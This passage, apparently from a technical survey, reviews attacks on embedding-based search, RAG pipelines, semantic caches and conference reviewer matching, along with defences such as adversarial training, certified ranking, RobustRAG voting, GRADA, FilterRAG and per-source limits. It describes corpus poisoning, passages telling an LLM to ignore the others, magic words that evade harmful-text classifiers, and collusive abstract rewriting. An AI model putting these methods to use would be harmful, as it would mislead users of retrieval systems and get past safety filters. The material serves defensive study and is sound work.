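Li, Lupart and colleagues avoided repeating the search by generating all their adversarial documents once, before training. They took 7,000 matching pairs from MS MARCO and built one nonsense document for each matching passage. They fine-tuned the retrieval model SimLM with these documents as non-matching texts. The attack's success rate fell on all six test collections, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms. Ranking quality rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training did not harm ordinary searches.

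The reduction is small. Li, Lupart and colleagues count an attack as successful if the nonsense document ranks above at least one relevant document. Before the extra training, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of the queries in a collection of arguments. A relative reduction of 7.9% would lower that to about 91%.

They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it tested only the attack used in training. They don't say whether they built new documents against the fine-tuned model, as a real attacker would, or reused documents built against the original. They also don't report a comparison with the same fine-tuning without nonsense documents, so the extra training itself may account for some of the improvement.

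There is some evidence on attacks outside the training data, but it concerns a reranker. Wu and colleagues trained one with two extra copies of each document, in which random synonyms replaced the original words, so making them required no search. The success rate of PRADA, an attack that chooses synonyms to raise a document's rank, fell from 96.7% to 57.0% on long web documents and from 91.4% to 64.6% on short passages. Training on random synonyms therefore gave partial protection against deliberately chosen ones, but it may not help against nonsense strings or newly written passages.

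A developer can also train the model to spread its embeddings out, which should reduce the advantage of a text near the mean. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 embedding model with a penalty for high cosines between documents. On a financial collection, the average cosine fell from 0.80 to 0.14, and ranking quality stayed the same. But the model did not become consistently more robust to misspelled or reworded queries, and the paper does not report a test against planted passages. That test would be worth doing because poisoning of MS MARCO succeeded more often on models with a higher average cosine, with a correlation of 0.91 across only seven models.

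### Under-trained and sticky tokens

Yüksel suspected that rare tokens helped the nonsense string in the prompt-recovery contest. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain how such tokens arise in language models. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text than they use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data can get its own token even if it hardly ever appears in the model's data. Training then barely adjusts that token's vector, and the model may behave strangely when the token appears. Land and Bartolo call such tokens under-trained and look for them in three steps:

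1. They convert each token to text and back, and exclude any that ordinary text can't produce.
2. They rank the remaining tokens by a sign of poor training. In many models, training gradually shrinks the input vectors of unused tokens, so a very short vector is suspicious. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, they measure how close each vector is to those of tokens known to be unused.
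3. They prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. If the model gives a token a probability below 1% even then, they count it as under-trained.

Under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, and the 2% shortlist seems to miss few of them. In a test on the language model OLMo, Land and Bartolo confirmed 175 under-trained tokens from the shortlist and 191 when they checked the whole vocabulary.

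An embedding model doesn't write text, so a developer has to replace the last step with another test. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Sticking to the Mean*, 2025) insert a token eight times into one of two sentences and measure the change in cosine similarity between the sentences. They call a token sticky if it consistently moves that similarity towards the average similarity between the model's token vectors. They found 868 sticky tokens in 40 embedding models. The contest's model, sentence-t5-base, has 21, including "lucrarea", the word at the end of Yüksel's string. On one search collection, inserting sticky tokens lowered this model's ranking quality from 28.6 to 13.7 out of 100, while ordinary tokens lowered it to 28.5.

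*Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (2025) recommends keeping misspellings, markup and rare foreign words out of the vocabulary. For a model that is already trained, it suggests resetting the vectors of such tokens to an average value and then fine-tuning. An attacker can still type an excluded word, but the tokenizer will split it into shorter pieces, which probably appeared more often in training. Resetting a token's vector leaves the embeddings of texts without that token unchanged, but the later fine-tuning changes them all.

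Cleaning the vocabulary can't remove every sticky token, because many are ordinary words. About 7% of the sticky tokens Chen and colleagues found are special markers and 22% contain characters from outside the English alphabet, but the rest include "hello", "human" and "carpet". Even "lucrarea" is a normal word in Romanian, so removing its token could worsen embeddings of Romanian text.

Cleaning the vocabulary also leaves the geometry of the embeddings unchanged. Some string will still have the highest average score, and the attacker can search for it among the remaining tokens. Subtracting the mean embedding addresses the geometry more directly. *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* reports that, on sentence-t5-base, this greatly reduced and sometimes eliminated the damage that the paper's adversarial words did to classifiers for harmful text.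 Those words were found before the correction was applied, so an attacker who expected it might find more effective ones.

### What can be proved

A model that resists every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no attack of a specified kind can succeed. Wu and colleagues developed CertDR, a method that certifies the top K results for a query. If the results are certified, nobody can move a document from below position K into the top K by replacing any number of its words with synonyms from a fixed list.

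CertDR uses randomised smoothing, which replaces a document's score with an average over many random variants of the document:

f̄(q, d) = the average of f(q, R)

Here f is the original score, between 0 and 1, for a query q and a document. CertDR makes each variant R by replacing every word of the document d with a random entry from that word's list of similar words, which includes the word itself.

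If a word and its synonym have nearly the same list, swapping them hardly changes which variants can occur, so the average can't change much. Let o_w be the smallest share of its list that the word w has in common with any of its synonyms. When the attacker can replace every word, the smoothed score can rise by at most

o_d = 1 − (the product of o_w over all words in d)

CertDR therefore certifies the top K if the smoothed scores at positions K and K + 1 differ by more than the largest o_d of any document below position K.

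This condition is hard to meet. Passages in MS MARCO average 58 words. If every word in a passage of that length shared 99% of its list with each of its synonyms, o_d would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or about 0.44. The document at position K would then have to lead the next one by more than 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap must also allow for sampling error, because CertDR estimates each average from 1,000 variants.

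Wu and colleagues tested a reranker on 200 queries and could certify the top ten results for 19 queries (9.5%) on short passages and six (3.0%) on long documents. Smoothing also made ordinary results worse. On long documents, mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the first relevant result appears in the top ten, fell from 0.443 to 0.364.

Smoothing would take less computation with an embedding model. The average dot product with many vectors equals the dot product with their average, so the operator could compute one smoothed vector for each passage in advance. But neighbouring search results often have nearly equal cosines, so very few queries would have a large enough gap for a certificate.

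*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker can change only a limited number of words but can replace them with any others. It hides random words in many copies of a document, compares each copy with a competing document and takes a vote. If an attacker changes three words of a 100-word document and each copy shows only ten words, about 73% of the copies contain none of the changed words, so the attacker has little influence on the vote. If the attacker changes 30 words, only about 2% of the copies contain none of them.

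Liu and colleagues report certifying the top ten for 58% of queries while losing 1% to 2% in ranking quality. The 58% isn't directly comparable with CertDR's 9.5%, because the two certificates allow different changes. They also report that PRADA succeeded 16.7% of the time against their method, compared with 57.4% against CertDR.

Both certificates start with a document that already ranks below the top K and limit how far certain word changes can raise it. They therefore don't cover text that the attacker writes from scratch, such as a new passage, a contest guess or a poisoned cache key. They mainly suit collections in which attackers edit existing pages.

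### Whether stronger models resist better

Yüksel expected stronger models to be harder to attack, because they might learn to push gibberish away from the centre of the embedding space, which would still exist and so leave them vulnerable. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues partly tested this by attacking eight open models with a faster version of the 2023 method, using the models' weights. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20. The last six models are built on LLMs.

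| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the newer models are much harder to attack than Contriever, and size seems to help. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% with the smallest Qwen3 embedding model (0.6 billion parameters) to 11.0% with the 8-billion-parameter version. But on Natural Questions, the 4-billion-parameter version resisted attacks slightly better than the largest one. Training evidently matters too, because ReasonEmbed also builds on Qwen3 but was easier to attack on all three collections.

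GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so outsiders can't say why the model resisted every attack. The number of sticky tokens in a model doesn't seem to be a good guide to how well it resists attacks. Chen and colleagues found 103 in a 7-billion-parameter version of GTE, more than in any other model they tested, although the study that attacked GTE may have used a different version.

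These low success rates may partly reflect a weak attack. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* found that the 2023 method often failed against E5 where a newer search succeeded. The planted passages also had to work for queries on many subjects, which is harder than targeting one topic. GTE's zero success rates are encouraging, but they don't show that it would resist a stronger search or a narrower attack.

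Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested passages built for one model against each of the others. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair of models, so passages still transfer poorly between these newer models, as Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 for earlier ones. Keeping the choice of model secret should help against an attacker who can only reuse passages built for other models. Li and colleagues did not test attackers who first train a substitute to imitate the target model, and they warn that this could work much better.

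Ben-Tov and Sharif's single-topic attack succeeded on at least 72% of queries against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, so the model shows little sign of the extra resistance that Yüksel thought possible.

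## Limiting what a high score can do

Some adversarial text will get a high score whatever the operator does, so limiting what a high score can do is worthwhile. An operator can make part of the decision at random, require several texts to agree, or restrict who can add texts. How well these measures work depends mostly on how many reviewers, passages or accounts the attacker controls, and less on how the attacker wrote the text.

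### Matching papers to reviewers

Large machine-learning conferences receive thousands of submissions and use software to assign them to reviewers. The software computes a similarity between each paper and each reviewer, then looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity. The inputs include the reviewer's bid, which states their interest in a paper, and a text-match score, usually based on the embedding model SPECTER. SPECTER's developers trained it to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other. The software embeds the submission's title and abstract and computes their cosine similarity to each paper in the reviewer's profile, by default the ten most recent. The text-match score is either the highest of these similarities or their mean.

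Collusion rings are groups of researchers who try to review each other's papers favourably. The computer-vision conference CVPR and the reviewing service ACL Rolling Review stopped using reviewers' bids on papers because reviewers could manipulate them. Reviewer assignment therefore depends more on text matching, which organisers generally assumed was safe. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024) tested that assumption in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*.

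In their attack, an author and a reviewer work together. The reviewer removes every paper from their profile except the one closest to the submission, as many conferences allow. The author then adds some of that paper's themes and vocabulary to the submission's abstract. The researchers used 3,218 papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2023 conference and 7,900 of its reviewers. They chose pairs in which the reviewer originally ranked between 20th and 1,001st for the paper, and had GPT-4 rewrite the abstracts automatically.

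| Reviewer's original rank | Ranked first after the attack (%) | In the top five after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 98 |
| 101 | 74 | 93 |
| 501 | 60 | 83 |
| 1,001 | 48 | 67 |

The conference platform OpenReview sets the similarity to zero for reviewers outside a paper's top 100, so a reviewer ranked 101st would hardly ever get the paper without cheating. A reviewer in the top five has a good chance of getting it, since most papers get three to six reviewers, but isn't guaranteed it because the software also has to balance workloads.

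A check for valid language would be little help, because the manipulated abstracts are fluent. Hsieh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to skim papers with either a manipulated abstract or one that an LLM had only paraphrased. The researchers called the abstract inconsistent with the paper in 24.2% of the manipulated cases and 6.3% of the paraphrased ones. None suspected manipulation, though nobody had told them to look for it. Even a suspicious reviewer would have trouble proving manipulation, since honest authors also write abstracts that don't quite fit their papers.

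The reviewer's profile is easier to protect than the abstract. Trimming the profile alone put 41% of the reviewers ranked 101st into the top five. Suppose one of a reviewer's ten papers has a cosine of 0.95 with the submission and the other nine have 0.70. The highest cosine is 0.95 and the mean is 0.725, but deleting the other nine papers raises the mean to 0.95. A conference that uses the mean therefore has to require a minimum number of papers. When reviewers had to keep their full profiles, rewriting the abstract put 32% of them in the top five when the score was the mean cosine and 49% when it was the highest cosine.

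Both changes make some honest matches worse. A reviewer who has recently changed fields would keep getting papers on the old subject. Hsieh and colleagues note that organisers generally prefer the highest cosine because it has given more accurate matches, and suggest the 75th percentile as a compromise. With ten papers, that is roughly the third-highest cosine, so one close paper would no longer be enough for a high score.

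### Capping the chance of any one pairing

A third of these attacks still succeed with full profiles and the mean, so the organisers may also want a limit that holds however high the score is. Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, provide one by choosing reviewers partly at random. Let S(r, p) be the similarity between reviewer r and paper p, and let F(r, p) be the probability that r gets p. Their method chooses the probabilities that maximise

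Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), with F(r, p) ≤ Q(r, p) for every pair

where the sum covers all pairs and Q is the cap that the organisers set. The probabilities for each paper must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and those for each reviewer must not exceed that reviewer's workload.

The software then draws an actual assignment with these probabilities. Drawing each pair separately could leave one paper with no reviewers and another with six. Instead, the method finds a loop of undecided pairs and shifts probability around it in a random direction until at least one pair is certain or impossible. It weights the two directions so that each pair's overall probability stays the same, and repeats this until every pair is decided. With two papers, two reviewers and all probabilities at 0.5, one coin toss decides who gets which paper, and each paper gets exactly one reviewer.

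With a cap of 0.5, a colluding reviewer who achieves a perfect similarity gets the paper at most half the time. The same limit applies to honest experts, which can lower the total similarity of the reviewers assigned. A paper that needs three reviewers must draw on at least six. If the best six have similarities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, the top three total 2.55. Choosing each of the six half the time gives an average total of 2.33, or 91% of that.

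The loss in total similarity was almost the same on real data. Jecmen and colleagues used similarities reconstructed from the ICLR 2018 conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers, and kept 90.8% of the best possible total with a cap of 0.5. The calculation took 41 seconds on an ordinary computer. They also simulated a reviewer who manipulates only the bids. Under the usual assignment, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper could always get it by bidding dishonestly. With the cap, this worked half the time.

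A 50% chance may still attract a colluder. If a conference rejects the paper, the author can arrange the same deal at another one, and two independent attempts give a 75% chance of at least one success. Organisers can lower the cap for pairs they distrust, such as a reviewer and an author who have worked together.

Larger rings are harder to stop. If two colluding reviewers each have a 50% chance of getting the same paper, and the draws are independent, at least one gets it 75% of the time and both get it 25% of the time. Two dishonest reviewers out of three can outvote the honest one, so the 25% figure may matter more. Jecmen and colleagues show that there is probably no efficient method for enforcing arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers. But if the organisers sort reviewers into separate groups, such as by university, the software can guarantee that no paper gets two reviewers from the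 same group. With random groups of 15, this rule didn't lower the total similarity any further.

Such a rule can guarantee that a colluder gets the paper. If two colluders are in the same group, each has a 50% chance, and they can never both get the paper, then exactly one of them always will. The organisers can avoid this by also capping the group's total probability at 50%, but they first have to guess who belongs together.

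According to Hsieh and colleagues, several real conferences have used randomised assignment with very little loss in match quality. They also reported their attack to the conference platform, which has since added safeguards that a major AI conference has used. Jecmen and colleagues point out that organisers don't know which reviewers were cheating, so nobody can measure how much manipulation such measures prevent.

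### Answering from each passage separately

A cap on individual pairings works because reviewers are fairly scarce, but an attacker can add another passage to a public collection with almost no effort. When an LLM answers from search results, it makes more sense to limit how much each passage can influence the answer. The LLM normally reads all the passages together, so a single passage can mislead it or contain an instruction to ignore the rest. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose RobustRAG, in which the LLM answers the question separately from each passage and the system then combines the answers.

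For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose a search returns ten passages, one of them planted. Of the nine genuine ones, six support Paris as the capital of France, two support Lyon and one has no answer. The planted passage can raise Lyon to three votes at most, so Paris wins whatever the attacker writes. In general, the winning answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. With one planted passage, a lead of one would not be enough, because the attacker could force a tie.

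Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a word. It then discards keywords that appear in too few answers. For short answers, the minimum is a fifth of the answers or three answers, whichever is smaller. The LLM writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passage.

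If six honest passages give Paris, three have no answer and the planted one gives Berlin, there are seven answers and the cut-off is 1.4. Paris is kept with a count of six, and Berlin is removed with a count of one. But if only three honest passages had an answer, the cut-off would fall to 0.8 and Berlin would be kept too. The attacker can also repeat a wrong word from one honest answer, raising its count to two. To prove that an answer is safe, Xiang and colleagues therefore try every combination of borderline keywords that the attacker could add or leave out, and check the worst result.

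For longer answers, RobustRAG can combine the LLM's predictions one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the LLM assigns when given each passage separately. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, which again limits its influence.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each dataset, with ten Google results per question. With the language model Mistral-7B and the keyword method, its accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, was 71% when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary search. For 38% of these questions, they could prove that no single planted passage, whatever it contained, would make the answer wrong. They could prove the same for 26% of the questions from Natural Questions. Unlike the ranking certificates described earlier, this guarantee covers passages that the attacker writes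 from scratch.

RobustRAG did much better against actual attacks than its proof guarantees. On RealtimeQA, the keyword method cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 15% and raised accuracy under attack from 16% to 72%, while the proof guarantees only 38%. Better attacks might bring accuracy closer to 38%, or the additional correct answers might be safe for reasons that the proof can't account for.

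The guarantee no longer holds once there are as many planted passages as useful honest ones. Xiang and colleagues could certify nothing when five of ten passages were planted. The guarantee therefore depends on something else, such as the search engine's own ranking, to keep most planted passages out. It also offers little for obscure facts, because if only one honest passage contains the answer, a vote can't distinguish it from a planted one.

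Isolating the passages also prevents the LLM from combining them. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone answers a question about where the film's director was born. Grouping passages in threes helps, and in one setting it removed a 7-point loss of accuracy. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one planted passage affects a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth, and the proof covers fewer questions.

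### Comparing the retrieved passages

Another option, which takes less computation, is to remove suspicious passages and let the LLM read the rest together as usual. In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a planted passage often resembles the question closely but has less in common with the honest passages. They report an average similarity of 0.82 between honest passages and 0.35 between planted and honest ones.

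GRADA retrieves ten passages, twice as many as the LLM will read, and links each pair with a weight

w = max( sim(i, j) − α × [ sim(i, q) + sim(j, q) ], 0 )

where i and j are passages, q is the question and α is 0.4. The best version measures similarity with BM25, averaged over both directions. The subtraction penalises passages for resembling the question. If two honest passages have a similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.60 to the question, the link between them has a weight of 0.32. If a planted passage has a similarity of 0.50 to an honest one and 0.90 to the question, the formula gives −0.10, so there is no link.

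GRADA then ranks the passages with a version of PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. Each passage repeatedly passes most of its score to the passages it is linked to, in proportion to the links' weights. This moves passages with strong links to other well-connected passages up the ranking and isolated ones down. The LLM receives the top five.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with RobustRAG's keyword method. The table gives percentages for GPT-3.5, with one planted PoisonedRAG passage per question. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one when there is no attack.

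| | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 59.0 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| Attack success, RobustRAG | 11.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Attack success, GRADA | 10.0 | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Accuracy, no defence | 64.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 |
| Accuracy, RobustRAG | 68.3 | 48.0 | 59.0 |
| Accuracy, GRADA | 50.0 | 62.0 | 75.3 |

Both defences stop most of the attacks, but they lose accuracy on different datasets. GRADA loses 14 points on HotpotQA, probably because its questions need facts from passages that don't resemble each other. RobustRAG loses 17 points on MS MARCO, far more than in its developers' own tests, possibly because several Google results often repeat the same answer, while a fixed collection may contain it only once.

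GRADA is also much faster, adding 0.05 seconds per question compared with 11.6 seconds for the keyword method, which has to call the LLM for every passage. In tests by RobustRAG's developers, who ran a small model on their own hardware, it took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary search. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can run the calls in parallel.

Zheng and colleagues planted one passage per question instead of PoisonedRAG's usual five, because the attack always succeeded with five. They argue that an operator could find and merge near-identical passages first. That would work on careless copies, but an attacker could have an LLM write five quite different passages supporting the same false claim. Those passages might still be similar enough to strengthen each other in the graph, in which case GRADA would promote them. The researchers acknowledge that the method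 gets weaker as the number of planted passages grows, and that it assumes planted passages are a minority.

FilterRAG makes no such assumption, because it examines each passage separately. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, observe that PoisonedRAG passages are packed with words from the question and from the attacker's answer. A small language model first answers the question from the passage. FilterRAG then computes

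density = occurrences in the passage of words similar to those in the question or the answer / number of different words in the passage

and discards the passage if the density reaches a chosen threshold.

For the question "What is the capital of France?", a planted passage might repeat the question and add "The capital of France is Berlin." All 12 words match the question or the answer, and seven of them are different, so the passage's FilterRAG density is 1.71. A longer honest passage with 70 different words and 14 matches has a density of 0.20. Without the copied question, the planted passage has a density of 1.00. But concise honest answers are dense too. "The capital of France is Paris" has the same density as the false sentence, so a threshold that catches the false one also removes the true one.

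A variant, ML-FilterRAG, trains a classifier on the density, perplexity and two other measures. This avoids choosing a threshold by hand but requires labelled examples of attacks. Edemacu and colleagues report that both versions keep performance close to that of the original search systems. However, they designed the filters around PoisonedRAG, and an attacker could lower the density by spreading the false claim through a longer passage of relevant text.

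*RAGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based filters like these fail against new styles of attack, and *Cordon-MAS* (2026) calls it fragile to assume that a system can find and remove poison before the LLM reads it. *Cordon-MAS* cites Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write passages that still work after paraphrasing and reranking. RobustRAG's guarantee is less vulnerable to such attacks because it depends on the number of planted passages, not their style.

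### Separating caches and controlling sources

Most of the defences for search work only while planted texts are a minority, so an operator also needs some control over who can add texts. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in the 2025 list of security risks for LLM applications published by OWASP, warns that flaws in how systems create, store or retrieve embeddings can let people inject harmful content, manipulate answers or read sensitive information. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition keeps all ten categories but reorders eight of them, so this entry's number may have changed. *What are vector and embedding weaknesses?*, a page from the security company SecureLayer7, recommends separate storage for each customer, access controls, checks on sources, and treating everything a search returns as untrusted.

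Separate storage is especially effective for semantic caches. If each customer's prompts can match only that customer's entries, as in the Microsoft configuration mentioned earlier, an outsider can't poison the answers, however well their key matches. Separate storage also prevents one customer from receiving an answer that contains another's private data. An attacker inside the same company can still poison its cache, so a large customer may want separate caches for departments or individual users.

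Giving each customer a separate cache means that fewer answers can be reused. Suppose 100 customers each ask the same question five times a day. A shared cache calls the LLM once and answers the other 499 requests from storage. With separate caches, the LLM has to answer once for each customer, so the caches serve only 400 of the 500 requests. The loss is smaller when each customer repeats the question more often, but if each asks only once, separating the caches reduces the share of requests served from storage from 99% to zero.

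An operator can recover some of this by sharing only answers that staff have checked, such as those to common support questions. Ordinary users' prompts would then create only private entries. Someone has to write and update the shared answers, so this suits a bank's help page better than a general chatbot.

The operator of a search collection usually can't give every user a separate copy, but can restrict who adds documents. A company handbook that only a few employees can edit is much harder to poison than a public forum. However, excluding the forum reduces coverage, since it may be the only place that discusses a new fault in a product. The operator can instead hold contributions from open sources for review, though this delays the addition of recent information.

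Provenance records show where each passage came from, who added it and when. They don't stop the first attack, because a planted passage with an accurate record is still false. They are mainly useful afterwards, when an operator who has found one planted passage can use them to find and remove everything else from the same account. A cache must also record which passages each stored answer was based on, or it will keep returning the false answer after those passages are removed. The records take little storage, but they must be preserved whenever the system splits, translates or summarises a document.

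The operator can use the same records to limit how many results come from one source. If no source can supply more than two of the ten passages, an attacker with a single account can cast at most two votes in RobustRAG. An answer that leads by three votes among the other eight passages is then safe, even if the attacker has planted hundreds of documents. Without the limit, the same attacker could supply all ten passages.

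The limit also applies to good sources. If a manufacturer's manual has the six best passages on a repair, the limit replaces four of them with weaker ones from elsewhere. The operator can exempt trusted sources, but an attacker who gets into one of those then faces no limit. Attackers can also open more accounts, and with five they could again fill all ten places. Limits per source therefore work best where a new identity is hard to obtain, for example because it requires a verified employer, a payment or a long record of honest contributions. Each of these requirements also keeps out some honest newcomers.

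## What the safeguards cannot settle and how to test them

Every safeguard described so far lets some adversarial text through. Researchers have given three arguments that some failures are unavoidable. Each argument holds under narrower conditions than it first seems to, so safeguards may still work outside those conditions.

### Locality against collision resistance

The comparison with hashes in Zhang, Liu and colleagues involves two goals that no function can achieve together for the same small change: locality, which lets paraphrases match, and the avalanche effect, which scrambles a cryptographic hash after any small change to the input. One strict version of the avalanche effect requires that flipping a single input bit flips each output bit with a probability of 50%.

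Hash collisions exist because a hash has more possible inputs than outputs. The avalanche effect makes them hard to find, since a near miss doesn't show an attacker what to try next. With an embedding, by contrast, replacing one word usually moves the score a little, so the attacker can keep the changes that raise it.

An ideal matcher could provide both locality, which requires prompts with the same meaning to have similar keys, and security, which requires prompts with different correct answers to have different keys. Current embedding models fall short because they also give similar vectors to some prompts with different answers, such as questions about the tallest and the second-tallest mountain in the Alps.

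Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on wrong matches. Let h be the probability that a new query matches a given stored answer, and let c be the probability that this answer is correct for a new query. Then

share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − c / h

If an answer is correct for a share c of queries and matches a share h, its correct matches make up at most c of all queries. They are therefore at most c/h of its matches, so at least 1 − c/h of its matches are wrong. For example, if an answer is correct for 1% of queries but matches 1.5% of them, at least a third of its matches are wrong. If it matches only 0.8%, the bound is negative, and any share of its matches could be wrong.

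The bound holds for any matching rule, including a perfect one, for which h equals c and the bound is zero. It therefore proves that a cache that matches too freely must make mistakes, but not that a stricter cache is open to attack. The evidence for that vulnerability is experimental, such as the key collision attack's 86% hit rate.

### What the pair of embeddings leaves out

Zhang, Yao and colleagues base a different argument on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be whether a stored answer is valid for a new query, X the full text of the key, query and answer, and Z the embeddings of the key and query. Then

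I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z) < I(V; X)

The term I(V; X | Z) is the information about validity that the text adds once the two embeddings are known. The inequality holds whenever this term is above zero, and no calculation on Z can recover the missing information.

Suppose half of all matches are valid, and whether a match is valid can always be determined from the text. The text then carries one bit of information about validity. If the best guess from the embeddings is always 90% likely to be right, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the embeddings carry only about 0.53 bits.

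A real embedding model may not lose this information in the strict sense. The small model in the common test set, e5-small-v2, outputs 384 numbers, or about 6,000 bits if each takes 16 bits. Specifying a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens takes about 300 bits, so every short prompt could have its own vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the text from the vector. Some of the gap may also come from the stored answer, which X includes and Z does not.

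The more useful claim is that no practical rule can extract enough information from the two vectors. The evidence comes from the classifier mentioned earlier, which had to recognise harmful CAP matches without training on any CAP examples. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also trained two others with different inputs, and the table compares all three at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. ADL and Echo are the two signs the Answer Check uses.

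| Input to the classifier | Harmful CAP matches blocked (%) | AUROC, harmful against failed CAP attacks | Honest keys with harmless instructions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of key and query | 61.5 | 0.572 | 3.5–7.4 |
| The same, plus the embedding of the answer | 76.3 | 0.736 | 3.4–6.6 |
| Deletion Gain, ADL and Echo | 96.7 | 0.769 | 8.8–9.5 |

In this test, the LLM always output the most probable next token, so the key alone determined the stored answer. The improvement from adding the answer's embedding must therefore come from information in the key's text that the classifier couldn't get from the key's embedding. A small neural network ranked the three inputs in the same order, so the result doesn't depend on one simple type of classifier, though a larger network might extract more.

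The AUROC column measures how well CAP attacks that planted a wrong answer can be separated from those that failed to. The classifier with only the two embeddings did little better than chance. Much of its 61.5% probably came from recognising how attack keys are worded rather than whether the answer was wrong. The three text-derived signals did better, but they also raised more false alarms on honest keys with harmless instructions.

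The limit applies to this pair of vectors, not to embeddings in general. Deletion Gain and ADL also use embeddings, but those of shortened keys and the stored answer. An operator can get around the limit by embedding more pieces of the text or reading the text directly.

### Detecting attacks and classifying correctly

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an adversarial input is closely linked to classifying it correctly, even though rejecting a suspicious input seems easier than working out what it is. The paper is about classifiers that attackers try to fool with slightly altered inputs, and its examples are images.

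Suppose a detector labels an original image x correctly. For every altered version within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Anyone with this detector can build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered image and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of that image for something the detector accepts, and use that label.

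The search always succeeds because x is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for that input must be correct. A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a detector that covers twice the distance.

Tramèr used this result to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. The developers of one claimed 75% accuracy on a standard image collection for changes up to a distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier known reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied similar breakthroughs in classification, which their developers had never claimed. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of them.

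The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps never add up to less than the direct distance. One minus the cosine doesn't qualify, because for vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the two steps are 0.13 each and the direct distance is 0.50. The angle between the vectors and the number of replaced words both qualify. The theorem therefore covers an attacker who replaces up to ten words of an existing page, and a reliable detector for that attacker would imply that a classifier exists that withstands five replacements.

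The proof also assumes that each attack starts from a legitimate input with a known correct label. A passage or cache key that the attacker writes from scratch may not be close to any such input, so the theorem gives no limit for it. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who insert one continuous string of any length. Two such insertions in different places don't make one continuous string, so the size of the insertion doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Tramèr mentions the same obstacle for attacks that cover one patch of an image.

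The theorem shows that a good detector could be turned into a robust classifier, though one far too slow to use because it has to search so many inputs. It does not rule out such a detector either. Tramèr expects the slow classifier to be about as hard to achieve as a fast one, because robust image classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. That is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof.

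Unlike a classifier, a cache also doesn't need to work out what a suspicious key meant, because it can reject the match and get a fresh answer from the LLM. For its operator, Tramèr's result is mainly a reason to distrust a simple filter that seems to stop every attack.

### Wrong matches without an attacker

Valid and invalid matches overlap in similarity even in ordinary traffic. In the replay of real prompts at a threshold of 0.90, 84.2% of cache hits were invalid for LMArena chat prompts, 85.8% for web searches, and 46.7% for prompts from classification tasks.

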